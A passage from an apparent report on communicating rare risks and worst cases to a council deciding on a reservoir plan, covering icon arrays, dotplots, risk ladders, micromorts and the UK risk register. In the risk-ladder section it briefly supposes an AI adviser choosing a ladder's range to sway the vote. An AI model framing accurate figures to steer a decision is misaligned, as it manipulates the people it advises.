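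Later evidence has not changed this result much. Ancker, Benda and Zikmund-Fisher (2024), in *Insufficient evidence for interactive or animated graphics for communicating probability*, found 181 studies of health risk graphics, of which only 24 included animation or interactivity. Some of the interactive graphics let people spin a dial or click on squares to find hidden cases of a disease. Overall, the animated and interactive graphics did not clearly improve understanding or change behaviour more than still ones, and a few made understanding worse. Animations sometimes did better than numbers alone, but a still picture might have too. The reviewers suggest that movement may distract people from the size of the risk, but they accept that researchers may not yet have tested the best designs.

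Simulation would be especially misleading for the dam, because a councillor who simulated the 20-year plan 100 times would have a 94% chance of never seeing a breach.

### Quantile dotplots

An icon array shows the chance of an event that either happens or does not. Many decisions depend on a quantity with a range of possible values, such as how long a bus will take to arrive. A *quantile dotplot* shows the distribution of such a quantity as a small number of dots, each representing an equally likely outcome. With 20 dots, each dot stands for a 5% chance, and dots pile up where outcomes are most likely. If 2 of the 20 dots lie before the eight-minute mark, there is about a 10% chance that the bus will come within eight minutes.

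To draw a quantile dotplot, software divides the distribution into slices of equal probability and puts a dot at the median of each. The ggdist function *stat_dotsinterval* places dot *i* of *n* at the (*i* − 0.5)/*n* quantile. With 20 dots, the first is at the 2.5th percentile and the last at the 97.5th.

*Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making* (Fernandes, Walls and colleagues, 2018) tested whether such plots improve decisions. In up to 40 rounds, 408 people decided when to walk to a bus stop. In one scenario, they earned 8 coins per minute watching television at home and 14 per minute at brunch with friends, but lost 14 per minute at the stop. The coins became a small cash bonus. The researchers compared what each choice would earn on average with what the best possible choice would earn.

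People who saw bus arrival predictions as 50-dot plots reached 97% of the best possible payoff, 5 percentage points more than people who saw only a predicted arrival time. Their choices were also more consistent. People did nearly as well with 20-dot plots, or with a curve showing the chance of still catching the bus at each moment. Sentences stating when a rider had to reach the stop for a 60% or 99% chance of catching the bus worked almost as well as the 20-dot plots, but sentences using 85% helped little. A single sentence gives only one cut-off, which may not suit the decision.

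*The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (2023) points out that every distribution in the experiment had a different average, so a perfect reasoner who knew the full set of distributions could have worked out all the probabilities from the predicted time alone. Although such a reasoner would have gained nothing from them, the dots may have helped participants by making the uncertainty easier to use.

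The experiment is a weak guide for a council for two other reasons. People saw the result of every choice, and those with the better displays improved by about 5 percentage points over the rounds, but a council votes on a dam only once and can't learn this way. The plots are also unfamiliar. In a pilot for *From Delays to Densities* (2024), people found a dotplot fuzzier than a smooth curve at first, and found it more concrete only after an explanation.

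### When the outcome is too rare to draw

A quantile dotplot can leave out a catastrophe without showing that anything is missing. Under the reservoir plan, the dam has a 99.94% chance of not breaching in 20 years. The last dot in a 20-dot plot of deaths is at the 97.5th percentile, and the last in a 50-dot plot is at the 99th, so every dot in both plots would sit at zero, just as it would if the council refused the plan.

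Adding dots solves this only once there are thousands of them. A breach first appears at about 830 dots if the council approves the plan and at about 2,500 if it refuses. A plot with 1,000 dots would therefore show one breach with the plan and none without it, wrongly suggesting that the plan creates all the danger. The breach that kills 1,200 people would first appear at about 8,300 dots.

Readers can misinterpret the tail even when it is visible. In *Subtleties of discretized density plots*, Jessica Hullman, who helped run the bus experiment, points out that the gaps between the outermost dots look like impossible values, though each of those dots stands for a wide range of outcomes.

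An icon array would at least show that the breach is possible, but showing its yearly chance of 3 in 100,000 would take 100,000 symbols. If each were 3 millimetres wide, the grid would be almost a metre across, and the reader would have to find three coloured symbols in it.

A longer period allows a smaller grid. Over 20 years the chance of a breach is 6 in 10,000, and a 100-by-100 grid of 2-millimetre squares just fits across a sheet of A4. Two squares could be one colour, for the breaches that would happen anyway, and four another, for those the plan adds. The symbols should not look like people, because each stands for one imagined run of 20 years and a councillor may otherwise think that 6 residents in 10,000 would die.

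An adviser can save more space by magnifying part of the array. To show a probability of 0.06%, the adviser draws 100 squares, each worth 1%, then enlarges one, divides it into 100 smaller squares and colours 6 of those. But the enlarged square looks exactly like the array for a road that floods in 6 winters out of 100.

The adviser could also draw a separate panel for the breach. It would state the chance of a breach as a number and use ten symbols to show ten possible breaches, nine that kill 100 people and one that kills 1,200. Unlike the other two methods, this keeps the worst outcome in view. But the panel shows only cases of harm, so it could make a breach seem more likely than it is. A risk ladder could help correct this by placing the chance of a breach on a vertical scale with those of other risks.

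No experiment seems to compare these methods for a risk as small as the dam's. The vaccine study only compared an icon array with no picture at all. Until someone runs such a test, the 20-year grid is the safest picture of the chance, because it shows both the true proportion and the plan's effect. The panel of ten breaches can go below the grid, under the heading "If the dam breaches", with "6 in 10,000 with the plan, 2 in 10,000 without it" printed beside both pictures.

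## Very small probabilities, risk ladders and everyday comparisons

A chance of 1 in 100,000 is a hundred times as large as a chance of 1 in 10 million, but many people have no feeling for the difference. They don't learn it from experience, because someone who faced both risks every year for a lifetime would almost certainly see neither event happen. A councillor can therefore understand the dam's figures and still not know how much weight to give them.

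Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001), in *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, studied what makes people sensitive to differences between low probabilities. In a set of experiments, they told lay people how likely a serious accident was at a chemical plant and gave them other risks for comparison, such as deaths in car accidents, to see whether they could judge which plants were safer. They concluded that people need fairly rich context to do this, with comparison scenarios placed along the probability scale. These experiments are closer to the reservoir case than most medical studies, because a chemical plant accident, like a dam failure, can harm many neighbours at once.

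A councillor can easily see that 3 in 100,000 is larger than 1 in 100,000, but may find it harder to judge whether either chance is big enough to worry about. Many people seem to decide this with a threshold. According to *Behavioral biases and heuristics in perceptions of COVID‐19 risks and prevention decisions*, once a risk's probability falls below some level of concern, they take no precautions against it and stop considering its consequences. A councillor whose threshold is 1 in 10,000 a year would treat the dam's risk as negligible with or without the plan, even though the plan triples it.

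Some people don't use the probability at all. Kunreuther, Meyer and colleagues report in *High Stakes Decision Making* that fewer than 20% of people mentioned probability when explaining a risky decision, even when researchers had given it to them. Recent events can influence people more than the probability does. The review *High impact low probability events* finds that people often neglect rare disasters beforehand and overestimate the risk of similar ones afterwards. A council might reject the reservoir plan just after a dam failed in another country and approve it five years later, although nothing about its own dam had changed.

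The legal scholar Sunstein (2002) sees a problem when people would pay as much to remove a risk of 1 in 100,000 as one of 1 in 1,000. If both are risks of the same disaster, removing the larger one prevents a hundred times as many deaths on average, so a town that paid the same for each could waste most of its safety budget.

### Risk ladders

A *risk ladder* is a vertical scale that places a risk among others ordered by size, with the largest at the top. It can supply the kind of context that Kunreuther and colleagues recommend. Even spacing doesn't work for very small chances, though. On an evenly spaced ladder 20 centimetres tall with 6 in 100 at the top, the dam's 3 in 100,000 would be a tenth of a millimetre above zero. Designers can avoid this with *logarithmic* spacing, in which each rung stands for a chance ten times as large as the rung below. A ladder for the reservoir might look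 like this:

```
Years out of 1,000,000 in which the event happens

100,000  ┬
         │   60,000  road floods, with the plan
         │   40,000  road floods, without the plan
 10,000  ┼   10,000  a "100-year" flood
         │
  1,000  ┼
         │
    100  ┼
         │       30  dam breaches, with the plan
     10  ┼       10  dam breaches, without the plan
         │        3  breach kills 1,200, with the plan
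      1  ┴        1  breach kills 1,200, without the plan
```

Logarithmic spacing shows ratios, so it can mislead in the same way as a relative risk. The plan adds a thousand times as many road floods as dam breaches, yet the dam's risk climbs almost half the distance between two rungs and the road's climbs less than a fifth. A risk halfway up this ladder is about 300 in a million, roughly a three-hundredth of the risk at the top, but a reader may assume it is half. An adviser should print the numbers beside the rungs and explain that each rung marks a risk ten times as likely as the one below it.

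Many ladders include *reference risks*, risks that readers already know something about. *An example of risk ladder*, from the European medicines project IMI PROTECT, shows a ladder for radon, a radioactive gas that can build up in houses and cause lung cancer. Few people know what a "picocurie per litre" of radon means, so the ladder also gives the number of cigarettes a day that would carry a similar risk. The project warns that people can find this comparison difficult and that smokers and non-smokers may interpret it differently.

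Keller, Siegrist and Visschers (2009), in *Effect of Risk Ladder Format on Risk Perception*, tested the radon ladder on 257 people from the general population. Participants saw a high, medium or low radon level on a ladder with or without the smoking comparison. The researchers also measured how well participants handled numbers. Keller (2011), in *Using a Familiar Risk Comparison Within a Risk Ladder*, summarizes the earlier experiments as showing that people of all abilities understand a familiar comparison on a ladder, and that it especially helps those who are less good with numbers.

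Readers may not look at the reference risks for long. Hess, Visschers and colleagues (2011), in *How do people perceive graphical risk communication?*, tracked the eyes of 47 people reading a risk ladder and found that they concentrated more on the risk in question than on the reference risks. People who felt less confident with numbers spent longer on the ladder. This favours using a few well-chosen reference risks over a long list.

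A ladder can also show an *action level*, the point at which an authority recommends action. In experiments on radon and asbestos, a recommended action level and specific advice for each range of results both helped people understand how serious a result was. If a dam regulator had set such a level, it might help the council more than any comparison with cigarettes. But it would also bring the regulator's values into the decision, so the adviser should say who chose the level and why.

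A risk's position on the ladder affects how people see it. In *High Risk or Low*, Sandman, Weinstein and Miller (1994) asked homeowners in New Jersey to imagine that a test had found a certain level of radon or asbestos in their homes. The homeowners read a brochure with a ladder that placed the same level either a quarter or three-quarters of the way up. The position changed how threatened people felt in both experiments, and in one it also changed how willing they were to do something about the contamination.

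The homeowners also responded to the actual size of the risk. They reacted the same way to 15 fibres per litre as to 450 fibres per cubic foot, which is roughly the same concentration, so the larger number on the test result did not sway them. A ladder can therefore give people useful information about a risk while also strengthening or weakening their reaction to it.

An AI could exploit this without changing any figures. The dam's 3 in 100,000 a year is about a tenth of the way up a ladder running from 1 in 100,000 to certainty, but almost nine-tenths of the way up one running from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10,000. Both ladders are accurate, and neither range is obviously the right one. The council could sensibly agree on one ladder in advance and require the AI to use it for every proposal, so that the AI can't choose its ends to suit a particular plan.

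### Comparisons with familiar risks

Advisers often compare a small risk with a single familiar one, such as being struck by lightning. A *micromort*, a one-in-a-million chance of death, gives such comparisons a common unit. Slovic and colleagues estimated in the 1970s that 1 car trip in 3.5 million in the United States ended in a death, which is about 0.3 micromorts a trip. The reservoir plan adds 0.0042 expected deaths a year among 2,000 people. That is about 2 micromorts a year for each person, or the risk of about seven of those car trips.

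Micromorts turn awkward decimals into small whole numbers with the same denominator, and an adviser can add them up. However, they cover only deaths, not injuries or ruined homes. They also don't show the period, which makes some comparisons misleading. The lifetime chance of being killed by lightning is about 1 in 300,000, or 3.3 micromorts. An adviser could truthfully say that the plan's annual risk of about 2 micromorts is lower than the lifetime risk from lightning. But over the plan's 20 years, each resident would face an extra 42 micromorts, nearly 13 times the lifetime risk from lightning.

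A comparison can also make a risk seem larger. Some doctors tell patients their "heart age", the age at which an average person would have the same risk of heart disease. *Beyond Fracture Probability* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that people told their heart age see their risk as higher and feel worse about it than people told their absolute risk. The effect is strongest in those whose heart age is above their real age. Critics worry that heart age could frighten people whose risk is low.

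*Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* acknowledges that small numbers need some context, but warns that it is hard, perhaps impossible, to choose a comparison that informs people without also persuading them. If the audience thinks two risks are different in kind, comparing them can seem unhelpful or even manipulative. For example, drivers choose to travel and benefit from it, whereas people downstream of the reservoir would face the extra danger because the council voted for it. A resident can reasonably accept a risk of two micromorts from driving and object to the same chance of death from the reservoir.

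In a 1988 manual for managers of chemical plants, Vincent Covello, Peter Sandman and Paul Slovic ranked comparisons by how acceptable they expected the public to find them. In a shortened form, with examples from the reservoir, the ranking is:

| Rank | Type of comparison | Reservoir example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (most acceptable) | The same risk at another time, a standard, or another estimate of the same risk | This dam's risk now and ten years ago |
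| 2 | Acting or not acting, alternative solutions, or the same risk elsewhere | The risk with and without the plan |
| 3 | An average and a peak, or one cause of a harm and all its causes | Deaths from a breach and from all local floods |
| 4 | Risk and cost, or other risks from the same source | Added deaths and money saved |
| 5 (rarely acceptable) | An unrelated risk | A dam breach and a car accident |

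The ranking was based on its authors' experience and judgement. In 1990, Emilie Roth and colleagues tested it by asking lay people to judge the manual's own examples, and the responses did not follow the predicted order. This counts against using the ranking as a general rule, although people judging sentences for a study may be more tolerant than angry neighbours at a public meeting. An adviser still has a good reason to compare the plan with refusing it, even if people prefer other comparisons, because the council is voting on those options.

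Some listeners don't see how an everyday comparison relates to their decision. Richter, Giroldi and colleagues (2025), in *Option talk and risk communication with people with limited health literacy*, held focus groups in the Netherlands with 11 experts, 8 family doctors and 6 people who had difficulty with health information. The doctors liked everyday comparisons. One compared rare complications to being run over by the large bus that drives down the narrow street outside the practice, but doubted that the odds were similar.

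The six patients did not find such comparisons useful. Some were confused when the conversation jumped from treatment to falling off a bicycle, and one took the message to be only that everything has risks. Experts were concerned that a comparison can belittle people's fears. One said that telling people vaccination is safer than lightning amounts to calling their worries nonsense. With only six patients, the study can't show how common these reactions are, but it does show that an adviser may find a comparison clear when the listener doesn't. Patients also learn little about a probability from a comparison with being hit by a bus unless they know how often that happens.

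### One resident's risk and the town's risk

"About 2 extra micromorts a year" accurately describes the plan's risk to a downstream resident, but it is an average for one person, so it doesn't show how many people would die at the same time. The figure would be the same if there were a 2.1 in a million yearly chance of a flood that killed all 2,000 residents together, or if each resident separately faced a 2.1 in a million yearly chance of a fatal fall.

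A very small probability does not show how many people are at risk. Some writers have suggested ignoring chances below 1 in 10,000, but *Against the De Minimis Principle* argues against treating any probability as negligible regardless of context. If each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, the expected number of deaths is 0.01 in a group of 100 people and 800,000 in a population of 8 billion.

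Some safety regulators set separate limits on the risk to individuals and to groups. *Environmental Project No. 1269* (2009), a Danish report on how European countries decide which accident risks are acceptable, finds that the countries have converged on similar limits. The yearly chance that such an accident kills any given member of the public should be below 1 in a million. For groups, an accident that kills one person should have a yearly chance below 1 in 1,000. This limit becomes 100 times stricter for each tenfold increase in deaths, so an accident that kills 100 people should have a yearly chance below 1 in 10 million.

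Applied to the reservoir, the two limits give very different impressions:

| Yearly chance, in a million | European limit | Without the plan | With the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| One resident dies in a breach | 1 | about 1 | about 3 |
| A breach kills at least 100 people | 0.1 | 10 | 30 |

With the plan, the individual risk is 3 times the limit and the collective risk is 300 times. Without it, the individual risk is roughly at the limit, but the collective risk is still 100 times the limit. A council that saw only the first row might think the present dam was just about acceptable.

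The council doesn't have to accept either limit, since the collective one contains a value judgement. The collective limit reduces the permitted chance a hundredfold whenever the number of deaths rises tenfold, so it allows only one-tenth as many expected deaths from accidents that are ten times larger. A tenfold reduction would have kept the permitted expected deaths the same. Under this limit, 100 deaths in one accident therefore count as much worse than 100 deaths in separate accidents.

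*Economics of Catastrophes* criticises this way of thinking as a "catastrophe mentality" that gives too much weight to concentrated losses. It notes that a 1994 air crash near Pittsburgh, which killed about 130 people, counted as a catastrophe, but the roughly 1,000 road deaths that week did not. The argument is weaker for a council that cares about whether the town could recover as well as the number of deaths.

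Individual and collective risks need separate comparisons. For a resident living downstream, the adviser could write, "Your chance of dying in a breach would be about 3 in a million each year with the plan and 1 in a million without it." For the council, the adviser could write, "The chance of a breach that kills at least 100 people within 20 years would be 6 in 10,000 with the plan and 2 in 10,000 without it." The resident's risk can be compared with other risks to one person, and the town's with other disasters that could kill many people at once. Comparing the chance of a breach with one person's chance of being struck by lightning would mix collective and individual risk.

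### Asking people to estimate a tiny chance

An AI may also need to ask people for a small probability, such as the chance of a breach that councillors would accept. Their answers can depend enormously on how they have to write them down.

The Forecasting Research Institute found an extreme case when it surveyed 912 college graduates about the probability of human extinction. They first gave their estimates as percentages. In a follow-up with people from the same sample, the institute showed ten example probabilities and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The examples included a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

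| Median estimate of the chance by 2100 | As a percentage | As "1 in X" |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

The estimate for AI was 600,000 times higher in the first format than in the second. A person who thinks extinction is possible but very unlikely might answer 2% in one format and 1 in many millions in the other. Many of these answers may therefore reflect a vague sense that the event is unlikely, and the format may largely determine the number.

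The follow-up both changed the answer format and added the examples, so it can't show how much each mattered. *Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood* (2015) suggests that both could have contributed. In three experiments, people's estimates of unlikely hazards differed greatly depending on whether they answered in the form "1 in x" or "x in 100,000". Seeing a risk ladder or a set of comparison risks did not reduce this gap, though comparison risks tended to curb extreme overestimates of rare events. Context that helps people interpret a probability therefore does not seem to make their own estimates consistent across answer formats.

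It is not clear which of the public's estimates is closer to the truth. The survey accompanied a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1%, and experts put it at 6%. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, said in an interview that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains" (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion hardly changed either group's view. The forecasters' records don't settle the question either, because the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no correlation between people's accuracy on short-term questions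 and their beliefs about these risks.

The follow-up tested only the public, and experts who have thought about a risk for years may be less affected by the format. Still, if the dam's 3 in 100,000 came from engineers' judgement, the AI should find out how they were asked for it. Asking them again in another format would be an easy check.

Asking the councillors to choose between concrete options is safer than asking them to name the highest acceptable chance of a breach. Someone who writes "0.1%" may not realise that this is 10 in 10,000, more than the plan's risk over 20 years. The AI could show the plan's £8 million saving beside the rise in risk from 2 to 6 in 10,000, and ask whether the saving is worth the added risk. It could then ask the same question with a rise to 20 or to 60 in 10,000. A councillor who gives the same answer every time may have a firm principle or may be ignoring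 the numbers, and the AI can ask which.

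## Choosing and describing a worst case

A tail risk needs to be described with a scenario as well as a probability. A councillor who knows only that the dam has a 6 in 10,000 chance of breaching within 20 years doesn't know whether people in the valley would have an hour to leave or five minutes, or whether the town would lose its hospital and schools. The council needs these details to judge, by its own values, how bad a breach would be. They also affect what the council can do, since a town that expects an hour's warning can plan an evacuation.

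The choice of worst-case scenario can decide the vote. An AI could describe a breach that kills 100 people or one that kills 1,200, and defend either as realistic. UK emergency planners face the same problem with floods, pandemics and terrorist attacks. They use a *reasonable worst-case scenario*, which the UK government defines in *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) as the worst plausible version of a risk once planners have excluded highly unlikely extremes.

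### The UK method, step by step

The government published its *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) on 14 July 2026. The register is the public version of an internal assessment of the most serious risks to the country, and covers 95 risks. Its intended readers are businesses, voluntary organisations and people who plan for emergencies, so a council without experience of emergency planning would need more explanation than the register gives.

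The "risk owner", whoever in government is responsible for a given risk, first drafts a scenario. Under official guidance released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), the scenario should be "challenging yet plausible" and based on evidence such as intelligence reports, accurate data or past events. Without a common rule, one owner might submit a best case and another a worst case, and nobody could compare them. The 2026 scenario for river flooding is a two-week flood in a large urban area, with electricity and telecommunications lost for several weeks. In the pandemic scenario, half the population falls ill.

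The owner then discards extreme or implausible versions. The scenario that remains is not a prediction of what is most likely to happen, a point the government makes in its *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025), which uses a similar method. Councillors could easily forget this, because the scenario may be the only version of the event that anyone has described to them.

The scenario then gets two scores from 1 to 5, one for likelihood and one for impact. The likelihood score covers the next five years for accidents and natural hazards, but only two years for malicious acts, because threats from attackers can change much faster. It gives the chance of the scenario itself, so the pandemic score does not cover milder pandemics. The impact score depends on the most severe consequences across seven areas, including human welfare, the economy and the environment.

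Finally, panels of experts from industry, charities, universities, local areas and government challenge the assessment. The government includes outsiders partly to avoid groupthink. If an AI drafts a scenario, decides what is too extreme to include and then scores the result, nobody else has challenged its work, and a second AI model may share its blind spots. For a dam, the council should have an independent engineer review the scenario before the vote.

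The reservoir's risks fall into these likelihood bands:

| Score | Chance within five years | Event in the reservoir case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.2% | Dam breaches, without the plan (0.005%) or with it (0.015%) |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | |
| 3 | 1–5% | |
| 4 | 5–25% | Road floods, without the plan (18%) |
| 5 | over 25% | Road floods, with the plan (27%) |

Like the official scales for probability words, the register does not show that the risk of a breach has tripled. The risk would have to rise another thirteenfold to leave the lowest band. That is reasonable for a register that ranks a country's risks rather than comparing two options for one dam.

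The two periods can also mislead readers, because a cyber-attack and a flood with the same score can have quite different yearly chances. A 10% chance over two years is about 5% a year, while a 10% chance over five years is about 2% a year.

People also disagree on what to call the bands. The government's guide labels the 5–25% chance of its pandemic scenario "High", and *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026), from BCI, a professional body for business continuity, likewise describes a "high likelihood". But Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* calls a 5–25% chance of an attack on data centres "highly unlikely". Either word is defensible, because a 10% chance is high for a catastrophe and low for most other things. As with other verbal probability terms, the percentage has to appear beside the word.

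### How people read likelihood and impact grids

The register plots its risks on a grid, often called a *risk matrix*, with likelihood on one side and impact on the other. Each boundary between likelihood bands is five times the one below it, so an event in band 5 is 625 times as likely as one in band 1. A reader who takes the scores at face value will think it is only five times as likely.

*How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) tested such grids in two online experiments with 2,699 people in the UK. Participants saw one or two imaginary flood risks and answered 18 questions comparing risks, such as which of two a council's flood defences had reduced more. In the first experiment, people who saw a standard grid averaged 7.6 correct answers, not significantly different from the 7.2 averaged by people who read a short paragraph instead. People who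 saw a grid whose cells grew larger towards the high-risk corner did slightly better than the paragraph group, averaging 7.75.

Changing the labels helped much more. In the second experiment, some people saw levels numbered 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and others saw the same levels numbered 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The researchers told both groups that each level was five times the one before. People who saw the 1-to-5 labels averaged 7.61 out of 18, and people who saw the fivefold labels averaged 10.39. The gain remained large when the researchers removed the questions that people could answer by reading a number off the axis.

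The grid itself seems to have helped little. With fivefold labels and a separate key, people who read a paragraph averaged 10.91, compared with 10.32 for those who saw a standard grid. A grid may be more useful for 95 risks than for two, but a council deciding on one plan has only a few to compare. Even with the better labels, people got more than 40% of the questions wrong.

Fivefold labels can also mislead about impact. The likelihood bands have measured boundaries, but the impact levels in the experiment were only words, ranked from "limited" to "catastrophic". Labelling the worst level 625 implies that somebody measured it to be 625 times as bad as the mildest. Sutherland and colleagues acknowledge that such numbers could make a rough assessment look precise. For a dam, the number of deaths is clearer than any impact score.

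People who regularly use a risk scale can still misread it. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* (Ebert, Miller and colleagues, 2025) examined a five-level scale that runs from "low" to "very high". Scientists take the danger to rise exponentially, multiplying from one level to the next. The researchers asked about 320 users of Scottish avalanche forecasts to estimate, for each level, the chance that a person crossing a large, steep slope would trigger an avalanche. The median answers were 5, 22, 50, 70 and 90 in 100, nearly a straight line. Only about one in ten users gave answers in which each step was larger than the one before. Among 19 professional forecasters, about one in five did so.

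The users also greatly overestimated the danger on any one slope. At the middle level, "considerable", their median estimate of the chance of an avalanche was 50%, but earlier research suggests that 1% is a reasonable upper limit. However, they underestimated how much the danger grows with each level. Estimates of the real increase range from about twofold to tenfold per level.

The answer format may explain part of this. Participants used a slider that accepted only whole numbers from 0 to 100, so nobody could answer 0.1%, and answers could triple steadily only if the lowest level was put at 1. But if the slider had been the main obstacle, many answers should have clustered near the bottom of the scale, and they did not.

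Ebert and colleagues point out that when the avalanche danger is "high", the chance of triggering an avalanche on a given slope may be about 10%. Calling that "likely" is inaccurate, but calling it "unlikely" could get someone killed, and a skier who learns the real figure may ignore it. They suggest telling people how many times higher the danger is than yesterday, or than at the lowest level. The same problem would arise with a dam. For the reservoir, "three times as likely" would serve the same purpose, provided the absolute figures are given too.

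### What an excluded extreme can cost

A risk grid shows only the scenarios that planners put on it, even if readers understand it perfectly. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, notes that the UK risk register has rated cyber-attacks on infrastructure, as a group, "moderate", but a total failure of the electricity network, which such an attack could cause, "catastrophic". Someone assessing the danger from hackers could find either rating, depending on which entry they looked up.

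In the reservoir case, the expected number of deaths per breach is:

(0.9 × 100) + (0.1 × 1,200) = 90 + 120 = 210

The form that kills 1,200 supplies 120 of those 210 deaths, or 57%. The 210 is no use as a description, because no breach would kill that number of people. Its use is to show how much each scenario contributes. The table compares four ways an adviser might do the calculation:

| How the adviser treats a breach | Expected deaths a year with the plan | Saving per extra expected death |
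|---|---|---|
| Includes both forms, each with its own chance | 0.0063 | £95 million |
| Leaves out the form that kills 1,200 | 0.0027 | £222 million |
| Assumes that every breach kills 100 | 0.0030 | £200 million |
| Assumes that every breach kills 1,200 | 0.0360 | £17 million |

Leaving out the extreme more than doubles the apparent saving for each life put at risk. In the last row, the adviser makes the opposite mistake and gives the worst breach the probability of any breach, which makes the expected loss almost six times too large. A cautious AI could easily do this by writing "a breach, which could kill 1,200 people, has a 3 in 100,000 chance each year". Both halves are true, but the yearly chance of 1,200 deaths is 3 in a million.

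The UK government's definition sets no probability below which an extreme becomes "highly unlikely", so it is unclear whether the UK method would exclude the 1,200-death breach. One planner might keep it because a 1 in 10 chance, if the dam fails, is too high to ignore. Another might drop it because its yearly chance is 3 in a million. By the second planner's standard, the 100-death breach might have to go too, since its yearly chance is only 27 in a million, and the assessment would then omit the dam entirely.

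Using probability alone to decide which outcomes to leave out can exclude those that contribute most to the expected loss. For example, an outcome that is ten times rarer than another but twelve times deadlier contributes more. A better rule is to keep adding rarer outcomes until those left out would contribute only a small share of the expected loss, such as 5%. The adviser should state the share used, because it is a matter of judgement. A council that gives extra weight to deaths in a single disaster has even more reason to consider extreme outcomes.

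For some risks, this rule never gives a stopping point. Suppose accidents become ten times rarer each time the death toll rises tenfold. Accidents that kill 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 people would then contribute equally to the expected loss, and the total would depend on how far up the scale the adviser went. The number of people in the valley limits the possible loss from the dam, but something like a new pathogen has no such limit nearby. For a risk of that kind, an adviser should say that the expected loss depends heavily on events nobody can estimate well.

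### Criticism of planning around one scenario

Covid-19 was much worse for the UK than the scenario its planners had written for a new infectious disease. That scenario, in the 2017 register, had up to 100 deaths, but Covid-19 killed more than 200,000 people in the UK. The register also had a scenario for pandemic flu, a familiar disease, with up to 750,000 deaths, but planners had not described a large outbreak of an unfamiliar disease.

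The inquiry's first report, published in July 2024, criticised this approach and recommended that the government stop relying on single reasonable worst-case scenarios and assess a wider range for each kind of risk. It also objected that planners had concentrated on coping with a pandemic's effects and given too little attention to preventing its spread. Similarly, a vivid account of the flooded valley below a dam may lead the council to discuss sirens and shelters, and to overlook that it could lower the reservoir before a big storm.

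A House of Lords committee had raised other objections in its 2021 report *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, including that the UK government's risk assessment was too secret and looked only two years ahead. The horizon for accidents and natural hazards is now five years. In its foreword to the 2023 register, the government said that edition was more transparent and reflected a better understanding of risk after Covid-19. The Cabinet Office also made that edition's pandemic scenario more generic to cover a broader range of diseases. *National Risk Register 2025* was the first edition to draw on a process that reassesses risks more regularly.

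The 2026 register has separate entries for tidal, river and surface water flooding. The guide usefully warns that a pandemic could make more or less than half the population ill, but it does not give the probability of a worse case. A reader cannot tell whether a pandemic that infected 70% of people would be almost as likely as the official scenario or a hundred times less likely.

In *Are we ready?* (November 2026), the House of Lords National Resilience Committee concluded that UK plans mostly deal with one emergency at a time, such as a power cut or a cyber-attack, and not with several that happen together or set one another off. The table of reservoir risks has the same weakness. It lists road flooding and a dam breach separately, but the storm that threatens the dam may also flood the riverside road. If that road is the main way out of the valley, a breach during a flood would trap people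 who could otherwise have escaped. A worst-case scenario should therefore include whatever else is likely to go wrong at the same time.

The House of Lords National Resilience Committee also called the government "squeamish" about telling the public what threats it faces, and argued that people would respond to openness with trust. This supports describing the extreme case instead of leaving it out, though how people react emotionally to a vivid scenario is a separate question.

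### Best case, worst case and most likely

Schwarze, Zelenski and colleagues (2020), in *Best Case/Worst Case*, describe a method they designed for surgeons to use in face-to-face conversations with patients whose illness may end their lives. The surgeon tells a short story about how each treatment might go and draws a simple diagram by hand to help the patient compare and discuss the options. According to Caton, Aird and colleagues (2024), in *Communicating health risk in chronic kidney disease*, clinicians describe the best, worst and most likely outcome of each treatment, drawing on their own knowledge while giving priority to what matters to the patient. For example, a surgeon might tell a frail patient that in the worst case they would spend weeks on a ventilator after an operation and die in hospital, and that in the most likely case they would survive but move to a nursing home.

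With this method, the patient hears a range of outcomes, so the objection to presenting a single scenario does not apply. The patient also hears what life would be like after each outcome, which a survival rate does not describe. If the most likely outcome is living in a nursing home, a patient who would hate that may give it more weight than the worst case.

The results so far are encouraging but limited. Caton and colleagues describe a pilot study with 16 clinicians and 30 older patients with serious kidney disease. Patients whose kidney specialists used the method were less likely to start dialysis and more likely to be referred to palliative care, which aims to relieve suffering. The study compared patients before and after the method was introduced, so something else could have caused the change. Caton and colleagues count the result as a positive influence on decisions. But a drop in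 dialysis is an improvement only if well-informed patients would have refused it, and we can't tell whether they would have from the treatment rate alone.

*Best Case/Worst Case Communication Tool for Trauma Intensive Care Units* (Fritz, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger project, which tested whether hospitals could use the method. The project introduced a version at eight trauma centres and reached more than 1,300 seriously injured older patients. Staff used it as intended, despite practical difficulties and some reluctance, and clinicians reported that it helped them and the patients' families. This was a quality improvement project, not a randomised trial, and the evidence about families came from the clinicians. The surgical review *Less Is More* also reports good effects on communication and patient involvement. None of these results show whether patients and families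 accurately understood how likely each outcome was.

That gap matters a great deal for a dam. Here is what the surgeons' method would tell the council about a breach:

| | Refuse the plan | Approve the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Best case | The dam holds | The dam holds |
| Most likely | The dam holds | The dam holds |
| Worst case | 1,200 people die | 1,200 people die |

The two columns are identical. In surgery, the options usually lead to different stories, such as weeks in intensive care or a quieter death at home, so people can choose based on the stories alone. But the reservoir plan changes only how likely each story is. A councillor who saw this table would reasonably conclude that the plan saves £8 million over 20 years and adds no danger to the valley.

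### A procedure for describing the tail

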